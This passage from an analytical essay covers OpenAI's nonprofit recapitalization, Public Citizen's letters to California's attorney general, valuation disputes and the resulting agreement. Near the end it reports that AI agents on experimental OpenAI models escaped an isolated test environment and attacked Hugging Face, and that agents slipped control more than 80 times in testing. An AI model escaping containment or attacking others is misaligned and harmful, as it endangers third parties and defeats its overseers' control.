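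The word "double" also overstates how much the shares add to the problem. In the structure OpenAI eventually adopted, the nonprofit's power over the board comes from a special class of stock. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26 percent equity stake and still control the board. The nonprofit also did not become the largest shareholder. Common Dreams put its final stake at $130 billion and Microsoft's at $135 billion.

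Paying independent charities would therefore not have weakened the nonprofit's control of the board. It could still have created a large shareholder that cared about the mission and did not answer to Altman. Tyler Whitmer of the Not for Private Gain coalition complained that the May plan left enforcement of the mission to "self interested shareholders" instead of the attorneys general, according to journalist Garrison Lovely's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025). A charity with a fifth of the shares would at least have had different interests from the other investors.

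### Whether $100 billion was enough

OpenAI's estimated value had risen from $86 billion to $500 billion in less than two years. Weissman accepted that new technology and a growing market share explained some of this, but thought most of it came from the change in corporate structure. He asked what the company would be worth if it kept the cap. The difference between that figure and $500 billion, he argued, was the least it should pay:

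minimum payment = $500 billion − value of the company with the cap

By this test, $100 billion is enough only if the capped company would be worth at least $400 billion. If it would be worth $300 billion, the payment should be $200 billion. For $100 billion to be enough, the end of the cap could account for at most $100 billion of the $414 billion rise, or about 24 percent. If it accounted for more than half, as Weissman believed, OpenAI owed more than $207 billion.

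OpenAI published no valuation of the company with the cap in place, so outsiders could not apply the test. They would also have had to adjust it for new investment, which raises a company's value by roughly the amount invested without any loss to the nonprofit. The adjustment is probably small. SoftBank could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed, according to Lovely, and investors from the 2024 round could reclaim $6.6 billion. If those were the only sums at stake, $100 billion would be enough if the capped company were worth about $383 billion, instead of $400 billion.

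A more serious problem is that a profit cap mainly determines who gets the profits, not how large they are. Suppose OpenAI is worth $500 billion with or without the cap, and the nonprofit's rights under the cap make up $200 billion of that. Weissman's formula would then give a minimum payment of zero, but a nonprofit that accepted even $100 billion would lose half the value of its rights.

The formula can also give too high a figure. Suppose instead that lifting the cap raises the company's value from $300 billion to $500 billion, and that the nonprofit's old rights were worth $80 billion. The formula gives $200 billion, the entire gain, but the nonprofit would already be better off with $100 billion in shares, a fifth of the more valuable company. It could reasonably bargain for more, since the cap could not be lifted without its consent, but the entire gain would be an opening demand rather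 than the minimum it should accept.

It would be better to compare what the nonprofit owned before and after. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit would receive the new shares in exchange for all its economic interests in the business, including the capped stake it had received in 2019 and its claim to profits above the caps. Weissman treated the $100 billion as payment for that claim alone, so he overstated how generous OpenAI's offer was.

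Mowshowitz makes a rough version of this comparison possible by citing Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps would let investors take at most about $272 billion. If the whole company was worth $500 billion, including the nonprofit's share, then the nonprofit's rights were worth at least $228 billion. That is just within the limit of $250 billion, or half the company, under Chan Loui's reading of the tax filing. The true figure could be well below $228 billion, because OpenAI had raised more money since Levine's estimate, and this would have increased the total that investors could take. The $500 billion was also a price for a company that investors expected to lose its cap. Still, Weissman's suspicion that $100 billion was too little looks sounder than the formula he used to support it.

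### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI's lawyers had made their fullest case for the revised plan on 15 May, four months before Weissman's letter. They were replying to the coalition that had petitioned Bonta in April rather than to Public Citizen. Like Weissman, the coalition had asked Bonta to move the nonprofit's assets to independent charities, so much of the reply also applies to his letter.

The lawyers' main point was that the nonprofit would keep control. It alone would appoint the PBC's directors, and it could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. This rules out most claims for a control premium. The lawyers also used the point about control to reject any new valuation of the charity's assets, but the nonprofit was still going to exchange its claim to profits above the caps for shares, and someone had to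 decide what that claim was worth.

Under the new plan, the nonprofit would also control a company with a weaker legal duty to its mission. The old operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, whereas Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of people the company's conduct affects. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who struck the wrong balance, but as Lovely points out, that power would not change their legal duties while they were in office. Lovely adds that no court had ever held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission. Weissman's letter doesn't mention this change in duties, though it is a stronger reason to think the plan was worse than the status quo than any he gave. Taylor partly addressed the problem in September by promising that the PBC's charter would make the mission the guide for safety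 decisions.

The lawyers also argued that the old structure was costing OpenAI money it needed to compete. OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because they could not get conventional shares, and that those who did invest had required it to change its structure soon. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI's October 2024 round was oversubscribed, which Lovely considered a contradiction. A round can be oversubscribed even if some investors have turned it down, but the report does suggest that the old structure had not yet stopped OpenAI from raising what it asked for.

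The lawyers denied that anyone had diverted the charity's assets in breach of trust. They also compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company that makes the Firefox browser and has partnered with Google and Yahoo. The comparison shows that a charity may lawfully own a business that earns money from commercial deals. It is less helpful on the profit cap, because Mozilla's foundation doesn't share its company's profits with outside investors. OpenAI was about to let its investors keep profits that had belonged to a charity, and whether that is a diversion depends on whether the charity received fair value in return.

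## What the attorney general did, and how much the letters mattered

### From questions to an agreement

Lamerdin sent OpenAI his questions about its assets on 6 December 2024, asked for its restructuring plan, and gave the company until 8 January to answer. Bonta's office told The Markup that it could not comment on an ongoing investigation, even to say whether OpenAI had replied. The office and OpenAI had probably been in contact for some weeks when Lamerdin sent his questions, because Bloomberg had reported talks between them in November.

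Musk asked the attorney general to join his lawsuit to stop the conversion, but the office refused on 14 April 2025. According to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the office said that Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public, and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood Musk's $97 billion bid, and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its existing nonprofit structure.

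Three weeks later OpenAI dropped its plan to free the business from nonprofit control. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. The two officials spent the next five months on the revised plan. On 5 September they also sent OpenAI the letter on chatbot safety that Weissman quoted a week later.

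In mid-October, OpenAI gave formal notice of its recapitalization, which would exchange its capped-profit interests for ordinary shares in a PBC. Bonta's office and OpenAI agreed on a memorandum of understanding (MOU) dated 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day.

### What California obtained

In the MOU, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) agreed not to object to the recapitalization, and OpenAI accepted several conditions. The nonprofit keeps the powers over the PBC that OpenAI's lawyers had described in May. These powers come from its special Class N shares and include a veto over new shares that can vote on directors.

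The strictest conditions concern safety. On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. For these decisions, the MOU restores the priority that the mission had under the old operating agreement. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can order the PBC to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve on the nonprofit's board without sitting on the PBC's.

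Bonta's office also gained a continuing role. Directors of the nonprofit must be available to meet with the office twice a year, and senior managers of the PBC every quarter. The nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of the headquarters out of California. The office may hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI also promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers, which probably reflects the September letter.

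The first condition in the MOU is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, and the preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. Bonta listed the headquarters among his gains in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Keeping OpenAI in California was a reason to negotiate unrelated to charity law, and it made outright rejection, which Weissman wanted, less attractive to the state.

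The agreement does much less to settle whether the nonprofit received a fair price. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company, worth some $130 billion. That was more than the $100 billion OpenAI had promised in September, but well below the roughly $228 billion that Levine's estimate implies for the nonprofit's old rights. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Like the old claim to profits above the caps, the warrant pays only if OpenAI succeeds on an enormous scale. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

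California took OpenAI's word that these terms were fair. According to the MOU, the office was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told it, including that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The state has some protection, because Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts. But OpenAI's word is a weak basis for a decision about $130 billion of charitable property, especially when Weissman's main complaint was that OpenAI's directors could not bargain with themselves.

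Delaware did more. Jennings hired independent lawyers and, as an independent financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. In her announcement, she gave no valuation and did not say whether Moelis judged the price fair. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. They may be right, but Moelis could have reached a conclusion that Jennings did not publish.

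Weissman got few of the specific things he had asked for:

| Public Citizen's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Investigate whether the business controlled the nonprofit (January 2024) | Bonta's office investigated OpenAI, but the MOU contains no finding on this question |
| Dissolve the nonprofit (January 2024 and September 2025) | The nonprofit survives as the OpenAI Foundation |
| Make the business pay at least $30 billion for control (September 2024) | No payment for control, which the nonprofit kept |
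| Give the public rights to AGI (September 2024) | No such rights |
| Have experts report to the attorney general on progress toward AGI (September 2024) | Regular meetings with OpenAI, and experts to review major corporate changes |
| Have the attorneys general set the price (December 2024) | Delaware hired a financial adviser; California relied on OpenAI's information |
| Pay an independent charity (December 2024 and September 2025) | The existing foundation received about 26 percent of the company |
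| Reject the restructuring (September 2025) | Both states let it proceed on conditions |

### Two opinions of the deal

Weissman condemned the agreement the day it became public. He said there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the nonprofit had exerted control since November 2023, and predicted it would leave its powers "dormant", according to Common Dreams (2025). He again urged both attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its resources to new organizations.

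The MOU supports his view of who was in charge. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a company on the business side, signed it for the charity. Lawyers often sign for affiliated companies, so this proves little about who made the decisions, but a charity negotiating at arm's length from its business would normally have had its own lawyer.

Not For Private Gain, the group behind Hedley and colleagues' open letter, was less critical. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, which would have left the attorneys general almost no oversight of the business. The group still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's mission. Compared with the structure OpenAI had used since 2019, the nonprofit had lost its power to manage the whole business and its right to govern AGI. Other shareholders could also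 now remove the PBC's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

The group regretted that the mission did not have to come first in other decisions, such as lobbying. OpenAI's lobbying was the first of Weissman's four examples in September, so even full compliance with the MOU would not resolve that complaint. The group also worried that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when the public needed caution.

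Much of the disagreement comes from what the deal was compared with. Weissman compared it with having a charity that was truly independent of the business, while Not For Private Gain mainly compared it with OpenAI's first proposal. Both thought the formal powers would achieve little if the directors did not use them. With one exception, the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* quoted Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, who saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the safety committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal but wanted to know who would be on it.

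Later testimony suggests that Weissman was too categorical. Kolter told the court in Musk's case in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had met no pushback, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging but noted that the public did not know when or why the committee had acted. The two delays are modest evidence of independence, but OpenAI's lawyers had given Bonta no evidence of this kind a year earlier.

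### Whether the letters made a difference

Weissman first wrote to Bonta more than eight months before Reuters reported the planned conversion. Public Citizen addressed the March 2024 letter to both Bonta and Lamerdin, and nine months later Lamerdin questioned OpenAI. His questions about value overlap with the September 2024 letter. Lamerdin had very likely read at least some of Weissman's argument before he wrote to the company.

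The letters may not have caused the inquiry. Lamerdin worked in the office's Charitable Trusts Section, which would naturally handle a question about OpenAI's assets. A charity regulator who learned of the conversion would want to know what the assets were worth and where they were going, even if no one had written in.

Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, opened her review two weeks after the Reuters report. Her office says she was reacting to news of the plan, and Public Citizen did not write to her until December. If the news was enough for Delaware to act, it was probably enough for California too.

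Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating OpenAI's restructuring plans for "the last year and a half". He was probably rounding up, since those plans first became public in September 2024. Weissman had used the same phrase loosely in January 2025 to describe his own campaign, which was then barely a year old. Taken literally, Bonta's statement would be good evidence that Public Citizen's letters mattered, because it would put the start of the investigation in April 2024, shortly after Weissman's second letter and well before the press knew of a conversion.

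Others were pressing similar points. Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024. On 12 December, six days after Lamerdin's letter, Meta urged Bonta to stop the conversion, so Meta's request cannot have prompted that inquiry. The coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) followed in April. It demanded a halt to the restructuring, an account of the full value of the charity's assets, and an independent recipient for them, which was close to Weissman's position. Hedley and colleagues published their letter the same month.

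The coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, grew to more than 60 organizations. In the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it describes itself as "one of the driving forces" behind California's investigation. But its petition came four months after Lamerdin's inquiry, although San Jose Inside reported in October 2025 that its members had been making their case for more than a year. The April 2025 petitions are more likely to have influenced OpenAI's change of plan in May than to have prompted the investigation, since the change came within weeks and OpenAI said it had listened to civic leaders as well as the attorneys general.

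The MOU credits no petitioner, but this is only weak evidence against Public Citizen's influence, because officials have little reason to thank campaigners in a legal agreement. The deal's terms are better evidence. The central condition is that the nonprofit keeps control, which Hedley and colleagues had demanded. Weissman had been willing to give up that control in exchange for money until September 2025, four months after OpenAI had agreed to preserve it. His more distinctive proposals, especially an independent recipient and public rights to AGI, are not in the agreement.

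Public Citizen therefore probably influenced when California's charity lawyers started thinking about OpenAI more than what they eventually obtained. Even the effect on timing is uncertain, since no official has said that the letters prompted any step in the review.

### The first year under the agreement

OpenAI appointed a second independent director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He joined only the foundation's board, leaving nine of its 11 directors on both boards. EyesOnOpenAI marked the anniversary of the MOU with its *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which credited OpenAI with meeting "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

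The coalition also pointed to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the MOU. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras. Bonta has good reason to ask how the board reviewed the deal, as he does with Merge Labs.

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance point by point in September, shortly before Christiano's appointment. It found OpenAI compliant, or presumably compliant, with most of the conditions. But it found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the business, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Taylor had testified in Musk's case that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and had called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Coming from the chair of both boards, this description is better evidence for Weissman's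 "rubber stamp" charge than most of the examples in his letters.

Musk's case, which went to trial in spring 2026, also led EyesOnOpenAI to reopen the question of what the nonprofit's assets were worth. In May it asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation and to review whether the MOU was working. Its members suspected that OpenAI had withheld important facts from him. If they could prove it, Bonta would no longer be bound by his promise not to object, though undoing a completed recapitalization would be difficult.

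A stock market listing would make it even harder, because new shareholders would have bought shares on the existing terms. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, wrote in July that OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork and might be worth up to $1 trillion. Not For Private Gain reported that the company was planning to list in 2027 or sooner, and asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N rights and the safety committee's powers would survive.

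The agreement faced its biggest test in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. Under the agreement, directors may consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions such as these. The group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with that condition but did not know whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings.

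Bonta sued the foundation and the PBC on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that he wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Public Citizen filed its own suit against AI developers the same month.

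Bonta's stated grounds are unfair competition and public nuisance, not charity law or a breach of the MOU. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) introduces OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business". Both grounds would apply to any company, so Bonta does not have to prove that the nonprofit's directors neglected its purpose. The MOU allows him to bring other cases, and a dispute over its own terms would go to the same San Francisco court.

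One of his allegations still bears on how well the agreement is working. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but by Xinhua's account it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The MOU required OpenAI to give the office timely information about its operations. If Bonta is right, the regular meetings he negotiated did not get him the information he needed, and he had to go to court for it. He is not asking the court to dissolve the nonprofit, and any penalties the foundation paid would presumably come out of the charitable assets he is responsible for protecting.
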